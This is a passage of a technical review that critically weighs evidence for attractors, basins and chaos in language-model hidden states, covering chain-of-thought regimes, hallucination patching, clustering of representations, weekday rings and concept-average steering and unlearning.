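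The criteria are fairly lenient. Kaplanski's main measurements use the last 4,000 characters, so overlap between successive measurements makes the first two easier to meet. The third only requires the embedding models to give similar results, so a loop that rarely revisits anything could meet it. The fourth allows the spread between runs to grow by up to 1.5% per step, or about 35% over 20 steps. "Attractor-like" is a reasonable label for these loops, but meeting three criteria is weak evidence of attraction.

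Two undisturbed runs of the text-continuation loop with the same starting text ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time. The loop might have several basins, with random sampling determining which one a run reaches. Or k-means may have divided a continuous range of texts, so that similar runs fell on opposite sides of a boundary.

Kaplanski then inserted text from the later part of another run of the same loop at the midpoint of 30-step runs. With 400 inserted tokens, 67% of runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed partner, only 32 percentage points more than the baseline. About 40 tokens were enough for 50% of runs to do so, but this threshold is uncertain (95% interval 8.5 to 242 tokens), and the 50% includes the baseline disagreement.

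In the user–agent dialogue, 20 tokens of off-topic text gave 70% disagreement and 400 tokens gave 58%. Since disagreement didn't grow with the amount of off-topic text, it could be high even without any. These percentages are therefore hard to interpret without the rate for undisturbed dialogues.

In the main experiment, the model could read only the last 12,000 characters. Of 200 runs that received 400 tokens, 69 changed cluster immediately. By the end, 32 of these (16% of all runs) were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the original one and 24 had moved elsewhere. These counts put 28% of runs outside their original cluster, but Kaplanski gives 36%, which is more than the 34.5% that initially moved.

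These figures depend strongly on the choice of clusters. The share of runs that moved to another cluster after the text was inserted and then stayed there was 10% with four k-means clusters and 39.5% with HDBSCAN. It never reached 50%, so the conclusion that most runs did not settle in a new cluster after the insertion is fairly robust.

The inserted text had a more lasting effect when the model could read everything. About half the runs left their original cluster and stayed out of it after 400 tokens, as did 75% to 80% after 1,500 tokens. Fewer runs stayed in the cluster they first moved to, with 51% doing so at 1,500 tokens (95% interval 41% to 61%) and 32% at 2,000 tokens. Most of the drop from 51% to 32% disappeared when Kaplanski extended the runs from 30 to 80 steps.

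Kaplanski attributes the difference between short and full memory to the inserted text. With short memory, the text leaves the model's context after 10 to 15 steps and the runs tend to drift away from it, whereas with full memory it stays in context for every remaining step. The runs with full memory could therefore stay displaced without having entered a new basin. Deleting the inserted text halfway through the remaining steps would test whether the text or a new basin keeps them displaced.

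The runs with short memory are closer to a proper perturbation test, but they don't show a strong return either. Only 13 of the 69 displaced runs (19%) ended in their original cluster. This rate would be more informative if compared with how often undisturbed runs leave and return to a cluster over the same steps.

In the loops that keep only the latest output, the inserted text replaced the model's output, so the loop started again from a different text. Almost every run seemed to be redirected. When Kaplanski showed the model the inserted text for one step but kept the model's own output as the next state, the share of redirected runs fell to between 12% and 32%. Resistance to a disturbance therefore depends on the loop's memory as well as the model.

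### Regimes in chains of thought

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and each sentence can count as one step. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded the final layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence. They collected about 40,000 transitions between sentences from eight models and removed the smallest transitions. Forty principal components accounted for about half the variance, so these states are only roughly low-dimensional.

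Carson and Reisizadeh first fitted one linear rule to predict each state from the previous one, which explained 51% of the variance (an R² of 0.51). Its errors formed several groups, and a Gaussian mixture model with four components described them well. They called these groups reasoning regimes and suggested they might correspond to activities such as breaking down a problem or combining results. A model that switches between four linear rules had an R² of 0.68 on new chains.

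The regimes are groups of prediction errors, so they don't have to be separate regions of state space. Take the rule

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e

where e is 1 or −1 with equal probability at each step. The best linear prediction is 0.5x(t), and its errors are always exactly 1 or −1. A mixture model would find two perfect groups, but in the long run the states themselves are spread evenly between −2 and 2. The groups describe the random input and don't correspond to two basins.

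Removing the small transitions also makes it harder to find basins. A state that has settled near an attractor moves little, so the filter would discard many of the steps on which it stays there. The filter could also help create separate groups. If movements in one direction follow a bell curve, removing the small ones leaves two groups, one on each side of zero.

The chains, about 9,800 in all, were also short, averaging only four transitions each after filtering. This is too few to show that a regime lasts for a long time, as a metastable set should.

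The improvement in prediction may still be real. In a separate comparison, the full model had an R² of 0.74, against 0.58 for a version with one regime and the same 40 components. However, Carson and Reisizadeh estimated the current regime with the forward–backward algorithm, which normally uses later states too. Their formula uses only states up to the present, but if the calculation included later ones, the model would have had information about the state it was supposed to predict.

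The fitted dynamics also depended on the language model. A version trained on Llama 2 70B solving maths problems had an R² of 0.73 on the same task and 0.65 on StrategyQA, a set of general reasoning questions. On Mistral 7B, the values were 0.48 and 0.37. So there is little reason to treat the four regimes as universal stages of reasoning.

In another experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into chains of about 50 sentences. After each sentence, they asked the language model about the false claim and computed a belief score, P(True)/(P(True) + P(False)), from its answer. Most scores were near 0 or 1. For Llama 2 70B, a separate model with three regimes predicted which side the final score would fall on with 88% accuracy.

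The belief score could have two peaks without two basins, because it is an S-shaped function of the difference between the model's logits for the two answers. If that difference were spread evenly between −6 and 6, 77% of belief scores would still be below 0.2 or above 0.8. The misinformation also stayed in the context, so a change of belief could last because the model kept processing it.

### Is hallucination a basin of attraction?

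Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, argues that a false answer is a stable basin that is easy for a model to enter and hard to leave. In the experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered each of 61 prompts 20 times. On 27 prompts, it gave at least two correct and at least two hallucinated answers. For example, it sometimes correctly named Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar and sometimes named Yangon.

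Correct and hallucinated runs usually diverged at the first generated token. This is weak evidence of separate basins, because a run that has produced "Yangon" continues from different text than one that has produced "Naypyidaw". Their hidden states would differ even if the model could easily switch answers later.

The main evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Akarlar patched one layer at a time and ran 24 trials per condition, three on each of eight prompts. Inserting a state from a hallucinated run into a correct one produced a hallucination in up to 87.5% of trials, while the reverse patch produced a correct answer in at most 33.3%.

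But when Akarlar reran these prompts without patching, only 10.4% of answers were correct. If patching made the model start its answer afresh, most correct runs would become hallucinations and few hallucinated runs would become correct. This would produce the asymmetry without any difference in stability.

Akarlar's results for all 28 layers allow a check. Adding up the 672 trials in each direction gives:

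| Patch | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated state into a correct run | 104 | 457 | 111 |
| Correct state into a hallucinated run | 107 | 452 | 113 |

After patching, a run was about equally likely to end with a correct answer whether it had started out correct or hallucinated. The simplest explanation is that neither the original run nor the inserted state mattered much and the model returned to its usual mix of answers, though their effects could also have cancelled out. The overall asymmetry is therefore poor evidence that hallucinations are more stable than correct answers.

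The highest rates could easily be chance results. If the true corruption rate were 68% at every layer, the highest rate among 28 layers would typically be about 87% with 24 trials per layer. If the true correction rate were 16%, the highest would typically be about 31%. Akarlar repeated the patch that had produced the 87.5% result in an experiment that varied the number of patched steps, and the corruption rate was 58%.

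The controls covered only patches meant to correct a hallucination. Inserting a state from one hallucinated run into another gave 12.5% correct answers, close to the rate without patching. No control inserted a state from one correct run into another. If that also produced hallucinations about two-thirds of the time, patching would be disrupting the answer regardless of which state was inserted.

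A fairer test would use prompts that the model answers correctly about half the time. One such prompt, "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", gave ten correct and ten hallucinated answers. If hallucinations on such prompts were still much harder to correct than to induce, the claim of asymmetric basins would be much stronger.

Patching four steps in a row instead of one raised the correction rate at layer 20 from 12.5% to 33.3%, which Akarlar interprets as escape from a deep basin. With 24 trials each, that is an increase from 3 successes to 8. Corruption also rose, from 58.3% to 75%, so longer patches may just carry more information about the inserted answer.

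Akarlar also clustered the hidden states at the end of each of the 61 prompts, before the model generated any text. Five k-means clusters explained 55% of the variance in hallucination rates. One cluster contained 13 of the 14 prompts with a false premise, and another contained 20 of the 22 about invented people, places or ideas.

These clusters largely reproduce the types of prompt. Akarlar trained a predictor on the same hidden states, and its predictions correlated with the hallucination rates at 0.78 across all the prompts, but at −0.20 among the false-premise prompts and −0.05 among those about invented things. The hidden states therefore distinguish risky types of prompt from safer ones, but they don't show that each type has its own basin. Akarlar also tried two to six clusters and highlighted five because that number best explained the hallucination rates, which makes the match between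 clusters and rates look somewhat stronger than it is.

### Chaos in chains of thought

Jaca and colleagues, by contrast, report evidence that small disturbances can send a chain of thought along a very different path. They added tiny random vectors to a prompt's embeddings and ran the model deterministically. The runs' hidden states separated in sudden jumps, but the distance between them stayed bounded. They found the same result with several distance measures and interpret it as a sign of chaos.

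The choice of tokens could explain the jumps. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, a tiny disturbance has no effect on the text until the top two tokens have almost equal scores. The disturbance can then change which one the model picks. From that point, the runs with and without the disturbance continue different texts, so the jump may be large even when the disturbance is tiny.

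The time until the jump could help distinguish this process from ordinary chaos, where differences grow exponentially. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.3 per token, a disturbance one-tenth the size would take about 8 more tokens to cause a visible separation. If the disturbance instead stayed the same size until it happened to change a close choice between tokens, reducing it to one-tenth would make the average wait about ten times as long. Both processes could also occur together.

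Bounded distances don't show that the paths share a chaotic attractor. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, and normalisation limits the size of many hidden states, so the distance between even two unrelated texts would stay bounded. Jaca and colleagues also found recurrence patterns similar to those of the Lorenz attractor, and fractal dimensions, especially in the last layers. These findings are consistent with chaos, but some random noise can also produce fractional dimensions.

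Two chains of thought might solve an equation in different orders and reach the same answer, even though their hidden states are far apart throughout. To test whether reasoning converges in a useful sense, one could perturb the same chain many times and compare the final answers as well as the paths of the hidden states.

Some models reason without choosing a token at every step, which removes this source of jumps. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) compares two training methods, CODI and COCONUT, using small GPT-2 models that feed a hidden state back as the next input. Based on 8,792 maths problems with six such steps each, the paper concludes that CODI behaves as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system.

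Their main measure of stability is the logarithm of the ratio of each step's length to the previous step's length. It is negative when the steps get shorter, but this doesn't mean that neighbouring states move closer together. For example, suppose each step adds the same vector to every state, and the vector halves in length each time. The measure is then ln 0.5, or about −0.69, although the distance between any two states never changes.

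In the version of CODI without extra supervision, however, successive steps mostly pointed in opposite directions, and a plot of the hidden states showed two dense groups. The model may alternate between two kinds of step, which would fit earlier work suggesting that its hidden states switch between storing and computing information. Colouring the points by step number would show whether the groups are stages that every problem passes through or alternative states that different problems settle into.

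## What are these methods used for in interpretability?

Interpretability researchers use these methods to find out what a network represents and to change how it behaves. Most of their results don't depend on attractors. Sorting pieces of text or regions of an image requires only clusters. Changing a value such as the day of the week requires the states to lie on a known shape, or manifold. Attraction matters when researchers want to predict where a state will go after an edit.

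### Sorting text by how a model responds to it

*Towards Spectroscopy* looks for groups among 780,000 token sequences, each consisting of a context x and the token y that follows it. The model is Pythia-14M, a language model with only 14 million parameters. The researchers don't cluster hidden states but susceptibilities. To compute these, they sample many slightly different versions w of the model's weights and calculate

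χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

where φ is a measurement on one attention head, ℓ is the model's error in predicting y after x, and L is its average error. Each sequence gets one such number per attention head. Two sequences have similar numbers if giving either one more weight in the training data would change the heads in similar ways. No update rule carries one of these vectors to another, so the question of attraction doesn't arise.

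The researchers find clusters by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours and looking for groups with low conductance. A group's conductance is the weight of the edges that leave it, divided by the total degree of its points. In the earlier graph of two triangles, each triangle has a conductance of 0.1/6.1, or about 0.016, while a single point has a conductance of 1. Adding the conductances of the two triangles gives the normalised cut. The search starts from one point and ranks the others by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps jumping back to the start. It then cuts the ranking where the group above the cut has the lowest conductance.

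This procedure found 510 clusters. Many of them separate different uses of one token. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks that mark italics. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign. Clusters can also follow each other in a regular order, as in HTML, where the opening bracket of a tag, its name, its attributes and the start of the closing tag have separate clusters.

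In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a theme that fitted more than 90% of their members. The researchers also compared the clusters with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature in the larger model Pythia-70M. This is modest support, because some clusters contain only one token, and any feature that responds to that token could match.

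For a better check, the researchers kept each cluster's members fixed and recomputed the susceptibilities in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters' conductance stayed well below 1, while that of random groups was about 1, so the clusters aren't specific to one small model. Random groups are an easy comparison, though. A harder test would compare the clusters with groups of sequences that end in the same token, to show how much the clusters reveal beyond the token's identity.

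### Stages of reasoning

In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) clustered the steps that three small language models wrote while solving problems. For each step, they reduced the final layer's hidden states to 128 dimensions, made them the rows of a matrix X, and computed XᵀX. They added this to the matrices of all earlier steps and kept the 64 largest eigenvalues of the sum. They then used k-means to sort the steps into five states and counted the moves between states to get a transition matrix.

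Yu and colleagues read the steps in each state and gave the states names such as "problem framing" and "answer synthesis". They also used the transition matrix to simulate chains of thought, and compared the average position of each state in simulated and real chains. The five states came in the same order in both kinds of chain for seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. They report a p-value of 0.001 for these matches, which is too low, because a random ordering of five states would match perfectly once in 120 times.

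The order may also be weak evidence about reasoning, because the method itself partly produces that order. Adding another matrix of the form XᵀX never lowers an eigenvalue, so each step's coordinates are at least as large as the previous step's. Even if a model wrote random tokens, the eigenvalues would grow with the length of the text, and k-means could divide the text into early, middle and late states. A chain would rarely leave the state with the largest eigenvalues, so that state could easily look like an attractor.

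The names of the states are also questionable. In Llama's answers to SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, "answer synthesis" comes third on average, before "scenario description" in fourth. A fairer analysis would use each step's own matrix, divided by the number of tokens in that step. If the same states still appeared in the same order, they would be more likely to reflect stages of reasoning.

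### Regions of an image

Earlier work on vision models has stronger checks, because people have labelled the objects in many images. In *Deciphering ‘What’ and ‘Where’ Visual Pathways*, Zhang, Yunis and Maire (2024) grouped image patches using a network's attention. For each attention head, they built a graph whose edge weights are how much the patches attend to each other. They then searched for a single set of patch coordinates that would give a good spectral clustering on average across all the graphs, so they didn't have to choose a layer.

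They ran k-means on the coordinates to divide each image into regions and compared these with labelled objects in 1,449 photographs. The score is the area that a region and an object share, divided by the area they cover together. For the image model CLIP, this method scored 0.78, while k-means on the final layer's features scored 0.57. For MAE, the scores were 0.74 and 0.48. The gain was small for DINO, from 0.74 to 0.78, because its final layer already separates objects well.

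They also compared two kinds of graph in Stable Diffusion, this time linking patches across images. Graphs based on similar values mostly grouped patches by object type and scored 25.4% on a test with 27 categories, compared with 12.4% for graphs based on queries and keys. The query–key graphs better reflected where a patch was in the image. Predicting a patch's position from the query–key graphs' coordinates gave a squared error of 19.5, compared with 43.1 for the value graphs.

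Zhang, Yunis and Maire conclude that the model handles "what" and "where" in separate pathways. The separation is only partial. Predicting position from the object labels alone gave an error of 72.0, so the value graphs must also contain some information about position. Still, the same patches form different groups depending on which vectors define the graph, and tests not used in the clustering support both groupings.

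### Circles for days and months

Clustering can also find continuous shapes if it is applied to the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders instead of hidden states, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Two dictionary vectors could span the plane of a ring, but both would be active for almost every state on it, and training penalises using many vectors at once. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many vectors around the ring, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, so they form a chain, and clustering puts the whole ring into one group. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares single dictionary vectors with groups of them as ways to describe the ring of months.

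For each of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues rebuilt the hidden states from that cluster's vectors alone and plotted them with PCA. Days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century each formed a ring in calendar order. The researchers also scored each cluster by how hard it was to split into two independent or mutually exclusive parts. The clusters for days, months, and years ranked 9th, 28th, and 15th, so the score narrowed the search, but finding the rings still required looking at the plots.

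A ring of weekdays could simply come from the statistics of language, so the researchers also tested whether models use it. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the day's hidden state to another day's position on the ring, and set everything outside the plane of the ring to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state.

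The ring found by clustering also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, using it made the model score the new answer 2.01 logits above the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for a ring fitted to the task at that layer. With the same two rings at layer 6, the clustered ring still put the new answer 2.32 logits ahead, while the fitted ring left the two answers with about equal scores.

Such interventions are necessary because a model can have rings for days and months without being able to solve problems about them. GPT-2 also has these rings, but it solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems, about as many as it would by guessing.

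### Are there states between the days?

Replacing Monday with Tuesday requires only seven positions, which don't have to lie on a continuous ring. To test for continuity, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The states for the early phrases lay closer to the previous day and those for the late phrases closer to the next, which suggests that the ring might represent time continuously.

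*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but questions this interpretation. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts to clock times. Pushing the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same length in a direction outside the ring, based on the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

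States between two days don't seem to represent uncertainty either. When a prompt was more ambiguous between two days, the state mostly moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. In ordinary web text, states for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the context shifted the states for all seven days in the same way. After Gupta and colleagues removed these shifts, seven separate clusters remained.

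They also moved the state around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and recorded the result at layer 28. The later state changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This resembles the two-well map, where differences between states shrink near the wells and grow near the boundary. This experiment gives better evidence of basin-like behaviour than clusters do, because it includes states that ordinary text rarely produces. But it showed only that the later state was less sensitive near a day than elsewhere, which doesn't establish that small disturbances shrink there. The scores for the names of the days also accounted for part of the pattern in the model's output, although a weaker pattern remained without them.

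The days of the week are discrete, so they may be especially likely to have separate states. Continuous concepts such as colour or temperature could behave differently.

### Concept attractors

An autoencoder's loop really can converge, so data-free probing and the detection of unfamiliar inputs can make use of its attractors. For ordinary language models, the claim of attraction is much harder to support. Chytas and Singh propose that, for prompts about one concept, the layers up to a certain depth have roughly the same effect as repeating the map

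φ(v) = Mv + t

where M is a matrix that shortens every vector. The map's single fixed point would be the attractor for that concept.

They fit a separate M and t for each concept, but a real model applies the same layers to every prompt. Layers that shrank all distances could have only one attractor, as with autoencoders. *Deep Neural Networks as Iterated Function Systems and a Generalization Bound* (2026) derives this for networks that meet a strong contraction condition. Separate attractors for Harry Potter and Star Wars would require layers that push some states apart, which φ can't describe. A good fit is also weak evidence because M has about 16.8 million entries in Llama 3.1 8B, far more than a few dozen prompts can determine.

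Chytas and Singh use averages in place of fixed points. They compute them at the layer where different concepts' averages are far apart and each concept's states lie close to their own average. They chose layer 24 for authors, 19 for programming languages and 27 for natural languages. Choosing the layer this way maximises separation, whether or not anything attracts the states.

Chytas and Singh tested the averages on TOFU, a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A model that has learned about all the authors must stop answering questions about some of them but keep answering questions about the others. Their method blocks an answer if the hidden state is too similar to the stored average for a forbidden author. The strongest competitor, ECO, trains a classifier to recognise forbidden questions and adds noise to them.

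In each cell below, the first number is utility, which combines nine scores on questions that the model should still answer (higher is better). The second is leakage, the overlap between the model's answers to forbidden questions and the true answers (lower is better).

| Method | 1% of authors forbidden | 5% forbidden | 10% forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.67 / 97.67 | 62.67 / 97.67 | 62.67 / 97.67 |
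| ECO | 62.57 / 3.32 | 62.57 / 7.62 | 62.35 / 6.94 |
| Chytas and Singh | 62.67 / 0.48 | 61.20 / 10.33 | 61.34 / 19.54 |

With two forbidden authors, the averages beat ECO on both measures, but with 20, they leak nearly three times as much and have slightly lower utility. The method is still useful because it needs no training and no examples of the authors that the model should remember.

### Attraction or separable averages?

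The filter requires only clusters, and these could form simply because most of the questions contain the author's name. The filter's performance declines possibly because each additional average is another chance to block a harmless question by mistake. The threshold may then have to rise, which lets more forbidden questions through.

Chytas and Singh also used averages to change a model's output. They subtracted the average state of toxic sentences from every token's state at layer 16. This reduced a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, but it also reduced a score for preserving the text from 73.2 to 61.3. A method that needs pairs of toxic and harmless sentences reached a toxicity score of 39.5.

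Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, use averages in a similar way, but they assume only that patterns in the hidden states recur, not that the states are attracted to them. They average the hidden states at every occurrence of a word or concept and keep the coordinates that vary least. Inserting the resulting pattern into the network changes how it generates text about that concept.

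If anything, the success of a push at one layer is slight evidence against strong attraction, because later layers should undo a small push away from an attractor. The toxicity intervention may have moved the states across a boundary, or the attraction may have been weak. Testing pushes of several sizes would help distinguish these explanations.

Another result is equally ambiguous. Chytas and Singh tried to make a model subtract 1 from three-digit numbers by adding an average state from examples of the task. An average over all the examples worked for 58% of the numbers, while an average over only the three-digit examples worked for 84%. They suggest that the general average falls between attractors, but it could also fall between ordinary clusters.

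The earlier test of mixing states from two groups could distinguish between these explanations if applied to the layer-10 states of new Harry Potter prompts, moving them towards the Star Wars average by different amounts. If the layers only preserve the separation between groups, a state moved 30% of the way should still be about 30% of the way at layer 24. If there are two attractors, it should end up much closer to the Harry Potter average, and larger shifts should suddenly make the state end up near the Star Wars average instead. In the two-well map, a state that starts 30% of the way from one well to the other is only 6% of the way after 14 steps.

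The experiment should change the states of all the tokens in the prompt, so that attention can't restore the original states. It also needs a comparison with pairs of prompts that don't represent two different concepts. If the same switch appears between any two prompts, each prompt may have its own stable region, and the switch wouldn't be evidence of an attractor for Harry Potter.

For a concept attractor, the differences between hidden states from prompts about the same concept should also shrink. *Hallucination Basins* (2026), which like Akarlar's patching experiments treats false answers as a trap for hidden states, defines a way to measure this. It measures the distance between a hidden state and a reference state at each layer, and calls a layer contractive in a region if the layer reduces this distance by at least a fixed factor.

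### How much intervention is needed?

A cluster can help researchers recognise a state. Confirming that the state is an attractor would also let them predict how quickly the network returns to it after a small edit. If they also knew the distance to the edge of the basin, they could predict how large an edit would have to be to change the outcome permanently.

Repeated pushes can move a state into another basin even when a single push of the same size can't. In the two-well map, a single push to the left has to be larger than 1 to move a state from 1 into the other basin. A push repeated at every step only has to be larger than about 0.0385, the strongest pull back towards 1 anywhere between 0 and 1. With a push of 0.03 per step, the state settles at 0.79 and returns to 1 when the pushes stop. With a push of 0.1 per step, it crosses into the other basin at the 14th step. The non-attracting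 twin has no such threshold, because the pushes add up.

The same reasoning applies to steering a language model, where researchers can vary the size of the push, the layer and the number of repetitions. If there is an attractor, pushes below some threshold should have little lasting effect, and small pushes should fade more at early layers than at late ones. The weekday results partly fit this pattern, since steering changed the model's behaviour in steps at layer 2 and more smoothly at layer 28. Gupta and colleagues offer another explanation for the smoother change at layer 28, which is that states so close to the output translate fairly directly into next-token scores.

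A threshold would also affect how to test an intervention meant to prevent harmful behaviour. If the intervention is too small to move the hidden state out of its basin, the state may look safe immediately afterwards but return to where it was a few layers later. Measuring the state at later layers and checking the model's output would show whether the change lasts.
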